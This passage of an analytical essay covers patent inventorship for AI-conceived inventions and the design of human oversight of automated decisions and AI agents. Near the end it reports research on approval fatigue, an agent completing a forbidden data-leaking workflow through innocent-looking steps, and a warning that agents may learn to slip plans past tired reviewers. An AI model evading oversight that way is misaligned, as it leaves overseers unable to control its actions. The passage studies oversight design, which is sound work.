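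Picking from 1,000 outputs is the hardest case. Under the 2024 guidance, writing a prompt to elicit a particular solution could be a significant contribution, but only giving a model a problem was not. 商傳媒 reports that Nixon Peabody draws a similar line in its advice. A researcher who gives a model genetic data from patients with a specific cancer and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions can argue that the model only carried out her instructions. A researcher who asks for every possible treatment must show that she did further creative selection or testing.

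Even a narrow prompt may describe only what the answer must achieve. A chemist who asks an AI to "find a polymer that sets in seawater at 5°C, contains no metal and costs less than $10 a kilogram" has set detailed requirements but hasn't identified a polymer that meets them. Choosing the output with the highest predicted strength adds little to her claim to be the inventor. Her claim is stronger if she rejects the top-ranked polymers because she realises that an unusual molecule further down the list could be modified to survive frost, and then works out the modification.

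The case law offers some support for people who select and test what a computer finds, but a lone user of AI may not be able to rely on it. In *Dana-Farber v. Ono*, a researcher named Freeman used an automated search tool to identify biological sequences, then ran experiments showing that several types of tumour express a certain protein. The Federal Circuit upheld his status as a joint inventor of a cancer treatment, although someone else had conceived the treatment itself. A chemist working alone with a model has no human partner to supply the rest of the conception, and the 2025 guidance does not allow the model to be that partner.

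The same problem affects someone who builds a model for the purpose. In 2024 the office used *Dana-Farber* to suggest that designing or training an AI system for a specific problem, to elicit a particular solution, could make someone an inventor. Under the conception test, however, the builder is closer to the scientist with the yeast. She hopes her model will produce a useful result, but she doesn't yet know what that result will be. This seems harsh when building the model was the difficult part. She might be able to patent the model or the search method, since she conceived those, but that would not give her a patent on the polymer.

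Under the 2024 guidance, owning or supervising the model does not make someone an inventor unless they also contribute significantly to the invention's conception. Thaler's argument based on ownership also failed in Britain.

### An algorithm that no person conceived

When the USPTO asked for comments on these questions in 2023, lawyers disagreed about whether AI could supply the inventive idea. The American Intellectual Property Law Association argued that humans still came up with the core concepts and made the core decisions. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, thought that AI was becoming able to make patentable contributions when a person had only given it a problem to work on.

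An October 2026 result on 3-SAT fits FICPI's description. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. With n variables, there are 2^n possible combinations. Computer scientists had widely assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input.

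No human conceived the core of the algorithm, though the result is correct and important. People at Anthropic built the model and had it work on mathematics, but neither act makes them inventors under the conception test. The problem was already famous, so choosing it at most set a research goal, and they did not have the algorithm in mind when they trained the model. A computer checked the result in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and the published paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". Someone who understands only parts of an algorithm can hardly have a definite idea of the complete invention.

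Whether anyone could patent such an algorithm is a separate question. American law does not allow patents on abstract mathematics, so a mathematician who had found the same algorithm by hand could not have patented it as such either. Britain has also had to decide when inventions involving AI qualify for patents. Scottish Legal News' *UKIPO updates patent examination guidance after Supreme Court AI ruling* reports that the UK Intellectual Property Office revised its guidance after a Supreme Court judgment. World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* covers the office's refusal of one AI company's patent. The American and British patent offices would have to consider whether an invention qualifies even if a human had conceived every part of it.

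A practical device might qualify for a patent. If an engineer thinks of a new machine for testing computer chips and works out how to use the 3-SAT algorithm in it, she can be the inventor of the machine. In 1853 the US Supreme Court held that it made no difference whether Samuel Morse, who invented the telegraph, got his information from books or from conversations with experts. Similarly, the engineer can take a published algorithm from an AI, as long as the idea for the machine is her own. If a model also designed the machine, the lack of a human inventor is again a problem.

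### Why a reviewer is not an inventor

Suppose a model gives a chemist a complete recipe for a glue. She spends a month checking it by studying the structure, repeating the calculations, making a batch and gluing two plates together in cold seawater. She has the authority, information and time to reject the recipe, so data protection law would treat a review like this as meaningful human involvement. But she did not invent the glue, because the recipe contained every feature of it before she started.

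By the end of the month, she has a definite idea of the complete glue in her mind, which could count as conception on a very literal reading. But the courts exclude ideas that someone has merely learned from another inventor. In *Solvay v. Honeywell*, the Federal Circuit found that deriving another's invention and appreciating what it was did not amount to conception.

The requirement of conception would exclude almost nobody if anyone who asked a model for an invention and understood the reply became its inventor. That would follow from an argument a patent owner might make, that the chemist could not have copied the invention from another inventor because a model is only a tool.

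The rules for plants are a better guide because a wild plant, like an invention made by AI, has no rival human inventor. The USPTO says that to patent a new plant variety, the inventor must have contributed to creating the plant, as well as recognising that it is unique and reproducing it. A gardener who only finds a remarkable tree and grows cuttings from it cannot patent it. The office applies the same rule to plants that people develop with AI. So an invention does not automatically belong to the first person who recognises its value, even if no other human created it.

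A reviewer can still invent something while checking. If the glue fails below 2°C and the chemist works out a new ingredient that fixes it, she has conceived the improved version. If she notices that the glue keeps barnacles off ships and develops a coating from it, that use may be her invention. If nobody could have predicted whether the recipe would work, she could argue that her successful experiment completed the conception. The 2024 guidance accepted this argument "in certain situations". The 2025 guidance does not mention it, but the rulings that support it still stand.

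To become an inventor, a reviewer has to add an idea of her own. Running a test to confirm a recipe would not normally be enough if the recipe already covers what the glue is, how to make it and what it does.

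## What the human-inventor rule achieves

Under the human-inventor rule, nobody can get a valid patent on a glue if a model supplies the whole recipe and a chemist only checks it. Once the glue is on sale, competitors may copy it. Critics of the rule think this discourages useful research, while defenders think machine-made inventions don't need patents. The rule's effects also depend on enforcement, which is weak because patent offices rarely ask who had the idea.

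### Incentives to build inventing machines

The best-known critic of the rule is the law professor Ryan Abbott, who leads the project behind the DABUS cases. He argues in *From augmenting to automating* that refusing to protect machine-made inventions weakens the incentive to develop machines that invent. The company that pays for such a machine will spend less on it if rivals can freely copy whatever it invents, even though, as defenders of the rule point out, the machine itself needs no reward.

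The company has other ways to earn money from its machine, such as patenting the machine itself. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, has patents on both its software and its molecules, according to IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025). American drug law also generally keeps generic copies of a new active ingredient off the market for at least five years after approval, whoever conceived it.

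Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and would earn $1.5 billion with a valid patent but only $0.6 billion without one. If q is the chance that a court voids the patent because no human conceived the drug, the company's expected earnings, in billions of dollars, are

1.5(1 − q) + 0.6q

The company breaks even if q is about 56%, so it can tolerate a lot of legal doubt. But if the drug would earn only $1.1 billion with a patent, the break-even point falls to 20%. Doubt about inventorship therefore stops marginal projects first. It also makes the remaining projects less valuable, and *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) recommends treating this doubt as a separate risk when valuing AI-assisted inventions.

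### Cheap inventions and floods of patents

Another defence of the rule is that inventions that cost little to develop need less protection, since patents exist partly to let inventors recover costs that copiers avoid. Rai, in *The Reliability Response*, accepts that this justification for patents would fail if AI made innovation dramatically cheaper than copying in every field, but does not expect that soon. An AI model might propose a drug molecule in an afternoon, but clinical trials can still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

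The human-inventor rule is a poor way to separate inventions that are cheap to develop from those that are expensive. It can deny a patent on a molecule that needs years of trials, yet allow one on an idea that took somebody an hour to think of. This is a good argument for rewarding investment no matter who or what had the idea.

Goldstein and Holman (2026), both patent lawyers, propose in *AI Is Inventing Molecules* that Congress let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor. But their proposal assumes that somebody already owns the invention. If no human conceived it, the model's developer and the company renting the model might both claim it, and their contract would have to settle who owns it. Researchers could also lose bonuses. Many companies pay employees a bonus for each patent, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Invents—But Should It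 Get Patents, Too?*, and an application without names would leave no record of who had earned the bonus.

Rewarding investment could also make it easier to flood the system with patents. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that wealthy organisations might use AI to build dense patent portfolios across broad areas of technology. Human inventors in those areas could then find most of the next steps already claimed.

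If applicants obeyed the human-inventor rule, it would limit patent filings to what people could conceive. But one person can sign a thousand applications, and the patent office will normally accept her claim to be the inventor. Filing fees and the requirement that an invention not be obvious may do more to prevent mass filing. Abbott favours an "inventive machine" standard, under which an invention would count as obvious if a machine could easily have found it. That would exclude many inventions that machines can produce easily, but it would also make patents harder for people to get.

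Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, cite a concern that a flood of plausible AI-generated documents could make worthwhile inventions unpatentable, because nobody can patent an invention that is already public. The human-inventor rule can't prevent this, since anyone may publish without naming an inventor.

### Nominal inventors and secrecy

Critics predict that companies will get around the rule by naming a person who did not conceive the invention, much as some employers add a reviewer in name only. IPWatchdog's *Professor Ryan Abbott on Why Patent Law Should Recognize AI Inventors* (2022) mentions people who argue that probably nobody could prove that a machine contributed more than they did.

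Critics also expect companies to keep more inventions secret. Goldstein and Holman make this argument about drug companies, although they concede that regulators require some disclosure before approving a drug. Secrecy works best for inventions like a manufacturing process or an algorithm that runs on a company's own servers, and badly for a glue that any competitor can buy and analyse.

These two predictions partly conflict. If a company can safely name a nominal inventor, it can get its patent and has little reason to hide the invention. Secrecy becomes attractive when courts start voiding such patents. Stricter enforcement would therefore probably reduce false naming but increase secrecy.

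Even when a company publishes its invention in a patent, the patent may contain nothing about how the company used AI. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) explains that a patent on a drug compound doesn't have to describe how the compound was discovered. The human-inventor rule gives companies another reason not to mention the AI model.

### How a wrong name can void a patent

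Like its American counterpart, the European Patent Office accepts the applicant's statement of who the inventor is. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) reports that the office checks that the named inventor is human but not that she invented anything. A human colleague whom the applicant left out can go to court, but a model cannot, so any challenge on its account is left to competitors.

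The Federal Circuit strengthened the position of companies accused of infringement on 2 April 2026 in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*. The patent owner wanted to add a co-inventor it had omitted, but could not find them. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) explains that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner can't correct the error. An owner can never correct it by adding an AI model as an inventor, though they might eventually find a missing person. The firm advises companies accused of infringement to consider seeking evidence of how the patent owner used AI.

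A company that knew its model had conceived the invention could face worse consequences. Thomson Reuters' *When AI drives discovery* (2026) warns that a challenger might accuse the company of inequitable conduct, or deceiving the patent office, which can make the whole patent unenforceable.

*Fortress Iron* may not apply to inventions made with AI, since the missing inventor in that case was human. A patent owner could argue that its list of inventors is complete because it names every human who took part. Goldstein and Holman would reply that the people on the list must still have conceived the whole invention between them. Steptoe's *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III* points out that courts and agencies have not yet decided how much of the work of conceiving a molecule a human must do.

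The threat of losing a patent matters most when the patent is valuable. If naming a false inventor creates a 5% chance that a court will void a $500 million drug patent, the expected loss is $25 million, so the company has good reason to make sure that a human conceived the drug. For a $200,000 patent with a 0.1% chance of being voided, the expected loss is only $200. The rule therefore does little to discourage companies from naming false inventors on minor patents, which would probably make up most of a flood of patents.

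### Records and contracts

Lawyers have responded to the risk by telling companies to keep better records. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises inventors to write down their ideas before running an AI tool and to record why they selected or changed an output. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, suggests that biotech companies document their prompts, experiment designs and modifications. Insilico's lawyer, Wang (2025), writes in *Navigating the USPTO’s AI inventorship guidance in AI-driven drug discovery* that the company keeps detailed logs or memos of what each team member contributed.

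A court should treat these records with some caution, because the company writes them with a future lawsuit in mind. The records can also hurt the company, since a log of the chemist's prompts may show that the model supplied the answer.

The rules on inventors can complicate collaborations too. Drug companies often pay AI firms to help design molecules and expect to own the results. Wang worries that an AI firm's scientists could become joint inventors if they contribute ideas, and then seek a share of the patent. Wang was writing about the 2024 guidance, but the test for human joint inventors still applies. The AI firm could avoid the problem by only following the client's instructions, but that would waste its scientists' expertise. A contract that assigns the rights in advance seems a better solution.

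### Who appears on patents for AI-designed drugs

The best-documented example is rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a lung disease, which is entering Phase III trials, usually the last stage before approval. Insilico's press release credits AI with identifying the drug's target and generative AI with designing its structure, but the patents name only humans as inventors. Le Fil IA's *Quand une IA conçoit un médicament, à qui revient le mérite ?* (2026) reports that the patent on the structure lists five inventors, including the chief executive.

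These five people may have been inventors in more than name. According to Steptoe, the company ran 30 generative models in parallel, but its scientists chose where on the target protein the molecule should bind and added a chemical constraint. They also decided which candidates to make and test. An older ruling may help them. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai*, the patent office's appeal board treated the researcher who identified an active compound among several as its inventor, because nobody had conceived it earlier. But a challenger could argue that Insilico's scientists did not have the molecule in mind until a model produced it.

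Goldstein and Holman describe an antibiotic, DN1, to which humans may have contributed less. Researchers set the goal and the selection criteria, and a model generated nearly 30 million candidate structures. The researchers made and tested 22 of them, and DN1 worked well against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections.

Another of their examples is less convincing. An AI system ranked adalimumab as the best existing drug for a form of Castleman's disease, a rare disorder of the lymph nodes, and a patient who received it went into long-term remission. But researchers had separately identified a protein called TNF as a promising target, and adalimumab is a well-known TNF blocker, so a doctor might easily have thought of trying it. Goldstein and Holman say they lack the facts to determine who the inventor was in any of their examples.

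In a 2025 study, Janet Freilich and Arti Rai examined 77 patents on drug compounds from companies that market themselves as AI drug developers, and matched each with a patent from another drug company. IPKat reports that 23% of the AI companies' patents included tests in living organisms, compared with 47% of the matched patents. Freilich and Rai worry that AI companies claim molecules too early and so discourage others from developing them. IPKat replies that patent law does not require such tests, and that a company has little reason to pay for patents on drugs it doesn't expect to sell.

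The AI companies listed about as many compounds per patent as the others, which is some evidence against a flood. But they filed these patents before large language models became widespread. The comparison may also understate any difference, because the other companies could have used AI without disclosing it. In the later *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs*, Freilich and Rai (2026) see signs of scientific progress in such patents, along with new legal challenges. Rai described a preliminary analysis in which the average AI-generated drug was no more novel than the comparison drugs.

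Figures on patent filings are even less helpful. American filings for AI technology have grown at least tenfold since 2015, according to *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (David, de Souza and Schommer, 2026). IFI Claims' *Inventing AI* puts worldwide growth in AI applications at 29% a year over the past decade. Both count inventions about AI, which include a new kind of chatbot but not a drug that a chatbot designed. Nobody can count the inventions that AI conceived, because applicants don't have to identify them.

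Responses to patent-office consultations don't fill this gap, because they record what interested parties think. For example, Abbott told the USPTO in his response that he was one of the attorneys trying to get patents for AI-generated inventions.

### Research jobs

The human-inventor rule guarantees work for very few researchers. Suppose two laboratories each produce 20 patents a year. In one, AI designs the products and robots make and test them, so the laboratory needs people only to conceive the inventions. The other still needs ten full-time researchers per patent to run experiments and interpret the results.

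| | Automated laboratory | Laboratory that needs researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers without the rule | 0 | 200 |
| Researchers with the rule, if conception takes a year per patent | 20 | 200 |
| Researchers with the rule, if conception takes a month per patent | About 2 | 200 |

The rule adds nobody to the second laboratory, because its teams already include people who conceive the inventions. If that laboratory later automated its work, the rule would save at most 20 of its 200 jobs, or about two if conception took a month. To keep all 200 people busy, the laboratory would have to produce ten times as many patents, or 120 times as many if conception took a month. The law sets no minimum time for conception, and the inventor could be the company's founder rather than an employed researcher. If the company named a nominal inventor, the rule might save no jobs.

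So far, companies that adopt AI seem to have named more inventors. Acharya and colleagues studied 2,600 listed American companies and 791,040 patents, comparing companies that had installed AI products with those that had not yet done so. Three years after adoption, patents per inventor had risen by 17.6% relative to the other companies. Adopters also produced more patents, employed more inventors, including more first-time inventors, and formed larger teams, although they could have produced their old number of patents with about 15% fewer inventors.

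This suggests that AI helped researchers more than it replaced them, but the companies filed these patents between 2011 and 2021, before today's models existed. The study also can't isolate the effect of the human-inventor rule, because the rule applied to all the companies. Names on patents are a poor measure of research jobs, because they leave out technicians who didn't help conceive the invention and would include people who were inventors in name only.

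The rule could even reduce employment. If a company abandons a drug because it doubts that its patent would survive in court, the people who would have run the trials lose that work. To measure the overall effect, researchers would need a country that dropped the rule and a similar one that kept it. South Africa's single patent naming DABUS is not enough for such a comparison. Shchetynin and colleagues propose an experiment in which companies, universities and patent offices would create test cases on AI-assisted inventions. The resulting decisions could clarify how much a human must contribute to a valid patent, but not how many researchers companies would employ without the rule.

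## Alternatives to reviewing every case

Reviewers who check every case spend most of their time on outputs that were already correct, and they have many chances to make those outputs wrong. An agency could instead have people review only doubtful cases, audit a sample, hear appeals, or prove that its oversight works before introducing it.

### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Suppose a model decides 1,000 housing claims and gets 20 wrong. It flags 100 claims as uncertain, including 15 of the 20 it got wrong. The reviewer again catches 50% of the wrong decisions they review and overrides 3% of the correct ones.

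| Cases reviewed | Model's errors that remain | Errors the reviewer adds | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 29.4 | About 39 |
| The 100 flagged | 12.5 | 2.6 | About 15 |

Selective review gives the best result and takes a tenth of the labour of full review. At these rates, review helps only where the model is wrong more than 5.7% of the time. The model is wrong on 15% of the flagged claims but only 0.6% of the others.

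This depends on which cases are flagged. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) sets out two requirements for a good triage rule: the model should be right on the cases it decides alone, and the cases it passes to people should be ones it would otherwise get wrong. If the flags were no better than chance, the 100 flagged claims would include only two of the 20 errors, and reviewing them would leave about 22 errors. Review reduces the number of errors only if the flagged claims include at least six of the 20.

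Errors made with high confidence are therefore the main danger. A wrong income figure in a tax record, for example, would not lower a model's confidence. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* also found that a language model's own probability estimate was a poor basis for a confidence threshold. An agency may therefore need another signal, such as disagreement between several models.

Flags can also miss errors that are concentrated in one group. If the five unflagged errors all fall on 50 claimants who sublet their homes, those claimants face a 10% error rate and nobody reviews their cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a different risk. Models tend to be most uncertain about under-represented groups, so people in those groups get unaided human decisions while everyone else gets decisions made with AI. This can widen the gap in accuracy between groups, presumably depending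 on how well the officials decide the cases they receive.

The example also assumes that the reviewer does equally well on flagged cases, which are probably harder. In an experiment with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld predictions likely to mislead them. This reduced the harm from inaccurate AI, but clinicians missed more of their patients' conditions.

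Reviewers may prefer checking selected cases to checking every one. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four small workshops in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many checked every answer, at about 15 seconds each, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline grades and the AI's known weaknesses.

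In the EU, Article 22 may stand in the way, because an unflagged refusal that nobody looks at is a solely automated decision.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of selective review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Half had the usual double reading. For the other half, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read each of the rest.

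| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the last scan seemed clear, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), an interim analysis of 80,033 women, found that AI cut the reading workload by 44.3%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) found a reduction of 44.2% for the whole trial. Both figures measure the number of readings rather than hours.

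These results are impressive, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from using the second reader selectively. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, which may explain much of the rise in sensitivity. A radiologist still read every scan, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The trial therefore supports using one reader instead of two for most scans, but it provides little evidence on whether any scans could go without a radiologist's review.

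AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which no radiologist read the scans that AI classified as low-risk, about two-thirds of the total. The programme detected 15% more cancers than standard double reading, but it also called back nearly 15% more women for further tests.

Confident errors are a problem in screening too. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which scans with a score of 10 included 87–90% of the cancers that screening had found, but only 45% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. The trial did not record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the scores worked equally well for every group.

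### Random audits

An agency that reviews only flagged cases needs a way to find errors in unflagged ones. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. Auditing positive outcomes matters because people don't usually appeal against benefits awarded to them by mistake.

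Audits are good at exposing systems that make very frequent errors. Michigan eventually overturned 93.5% of the fraud findings that its software had made alone. If officials had investigated 20 of those findings at random in the first month, they would probably have found about 19 to be wrong.

Rare errors are much harder to find. In the housing example, a 10% audit of the 900 unflagged claims covers 90 claims and has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five errors. An auditor with the same detection and false override rates as the reviewer would report about three errors in those 90 claims, and more than nine in ten of those reports would be false alarms. Auditors therefore need more time and better information for each case than ordinary reviewers, which is feasible because they see so few cases.

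Most claimants don't benefit directly from an audit. It helps those outside the sample only if the agency finds a fault and then reopens similar cases.

### A human on appeal

Appeals come closest to what the dignity argument asks for, and they can bring in facts that the model lacked.

How many errors appeals correct depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose the model refuses 300 of the 1,000 claims, 12 of them wrongly. If a quarter of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and a tenth of those rightly refused, officials receive about 32 appeals. If they correct 80% of the wrongful refusals and wrongly reverse 3% of the right ones, total errors fall only from 20 to about 18.5. If all 12 wrongly refused claimants appealed, the total would be about 11. If officials instead decided every appeal correctly but no more of these claimants appealed, the total would be 17.

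Claimants can't contest a decision they never learn of, as happened in Michigan. Huq warns that others may lack the means or know-how to contest one. Most benefit claimants don't have a human rights organisation acting for them, as the French drivers in the Uber case did.

Unequal appeals also distort what the agency learns. The EDPS recommends accessible appeals and using feedback from the people affected to update the system. But if appeals come from half of the wrongly refused claimants who have an adviser and only a tenth of those who don't, the agency will mostly hear about errors in the first group and may improve the model mostly for them. To correct for this, it could telephone a random sample of refused claimants who did not appeal. It could also state the facts it relied on in the refusal letter, so that claimants can spot errors such as a wrong income figure.

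### Approval before adoption

Green, who thinks that human oversight gives false assurance, would move most of the scrutiny to the decision to adopt an algorithm. He calls this institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it. Then the public or an elected body would have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

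Green would ban some uses of algorithms outright and, for the rest, base the algorithm's role on how much discretion the decision requires and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, transparent tests.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
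| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit |

In one corner of this table, Green's view is close to that of Lobel, who wants to let machines decide when they perform better. Green accepts that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse. A housing benefit with fixed income limits might belong in that corner, but sentencing would not.

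For the public stage, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. American state and federal agencies could publish a proposal and respond to comments, as they already do for new regulations. Either process would make it harder for an agency's leaders to blame a caseworker later, because the leaders themselves would have signed the justification for the system.

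Public approval doesn't measure a model's accuracy, as Flint's rejection of its water-pipe model shows. Approval can also become outdated if the vendor replaces the model a few months after the council votes on it.

### Testing whether oversight works

Green's first stage requires experiments before a system is adopted, initially with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. None of the oversight policies he surveyed in 2022 required such tests. The proposal in The Parliament Magazine would add randomised trials to the EU's conformity assessments, which high-risk systems must pass before they go on the market. It would also have the law acknowledge that human oversight may never work for some systems.

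Such a trial needs many cases if the model rarely makes errors. Researchers need roughly 100 wrong outputs to measure a detection rate of about 50% to within 10 percentage points. A model that gets 2% of claims wrong produces that many in 5,000 claims. Planting errors is quicker, but it makes errors unrealistically common.

The EDPS checklist covers what should happen after the system is in use. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and sets no pass mark, so an institution could tick most of the boxes without knowing whether its reviewers catch anything. But several items would produce evidence or give reviewers real power:

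- regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond
- periodically testing how staff decide without the system
- setting a maximum workload for each shift
- letting staff halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a general fault
- reassessing the oversight whenever the system changes.

The power to halt the system may matter most, because an official who keeps seeing the same odd refusal can use it to protect people whose cases she will never review.

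The EDPS also recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects. The benefit depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose two officials each review all 1,000 housing claims, assuming the usual rates and unrelated mistakes. If either can override the model, about 63 decisions end up wrong. If both must agree to an override, about 16 do. Requiring agreement wouldn't double the staff needed, because the second official only has to see the 39 or so claims that the first wants to change. Real officials often make the same mistakes, so the true gain would be smaller, but a second opinion on overrides still seems to be a way to protect correct decisions with little extra work.

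### Agents that act in many steps

An AI agent completes a task in a series of actions, such as searching records, editing files and sending messages. Many agents request a person's approval for each consequential action. If a benefits agent took 40 consequential actions per claim, officials would receive 40,000 approval requests for every 1,000 claims.

People soon stop reading requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

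Anthropic was defending a decision to make the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might do better. The announcement does not include the number of safe commands the check wrongly blocked in the experiment. Still, the gap is very large. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

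*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of harm to users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the 105, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed the command but not its effect on the files.

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a harmful sequence of steps when each step looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so the request does not reveal the problem.

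The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
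| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers who were given more information clearly stopped more harmful actions, but they also refused more legitimate requests. Organising the information helped them stop slightly more harmful actions, though that further gain could be due to chance. If allowing a harmful action is as bad as refusing a legitimate request, the break-even error rate is between 15% and 16% for all four displays. The fuller displays are worth having mainly because leaking a client's data is usually much worse than delaying an email.

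Asking reviewers to approve fewer actions may also help. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires as requests pile up, and found that sending her every action was less safe than sending her only some. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, but Anthropic's testers did get worse as sessions went on. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one bad action among many routine ones.

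People seem more willing to question a whole plan than a single action. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of its proposed plans, compared with 3% of its individual actions, although many of those rejections may concern taste rather than safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They apparently choose to move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop).

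Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend limiting what an agent may do without permission and letting people review related actions as a batch. They argue that better displays alone can't prevent fatigue in long sessions, so they also recommend planted errors, breaks and regular practice without AI. They warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, agents may learn to get past tired reviewers by writing confident plans that are easy to skim.

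For a benefits agent, an official could approve the general procedure once, bar the agent from contacting employers or stopping payments by itself, and review each proposed refusal and the records behind it. She would make one decision per refused claim instead of 40.

### Which aim each design serves

| Design | Accuracy | Contest | Accountability | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | Helps if the model is weak, harms if it is strong | Only if the reviewer hears the person | Names a reviewer, who may have little control | Most hours |
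| Selective review | Good if the flags find the errors | Little | Leaves unflagged cases to managers | Few hours |
| Random audits | Finds common faults | None | Gives evidence about managers' choices | Few hours, for skilled staff |
| Appeals | Depends on who appeals | Strong | An official must answer the person | Depends on the number of appeals |
| Institutional oversight | Can keep out bad systems | Public, not individual | Strong for agency leaders | Keeps people deciding where algorithms are unproven |
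| Testing oversight before use | Strong until the system changes | None | Shows what leaders knew | Few hours |
| Reviewing an agent's plan and result | Probably better than approving each step | Only if the person is heard | Clear if the reviewer sees the consequences | Fewer hours than approving each step |

An agency can combine several of these alternatives in less time than full review takes. At six minutes a case, reviewing all 1,000 housing claims takes 100 hours. Reviewing the 100 flagged claims takes 10 hours, auditing 90 others takes 9, and hearing 32 appeals for an hour each takes 32, for a total of 51 hours. Claimants who appeal would get a proper hearing, and the agency would have some evidence about the unflagged claims.

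The combination would cut reviewers' hours by about half, so it would do little to protect jobs unless reviewers had other work to do. Radiologists in Swedish screening probably have other work. Gommers told HealthDay that they could spend the time they save on other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. A benefits agency with a fixed number of claims has no similar backlog, so its managers may cut posts instead.
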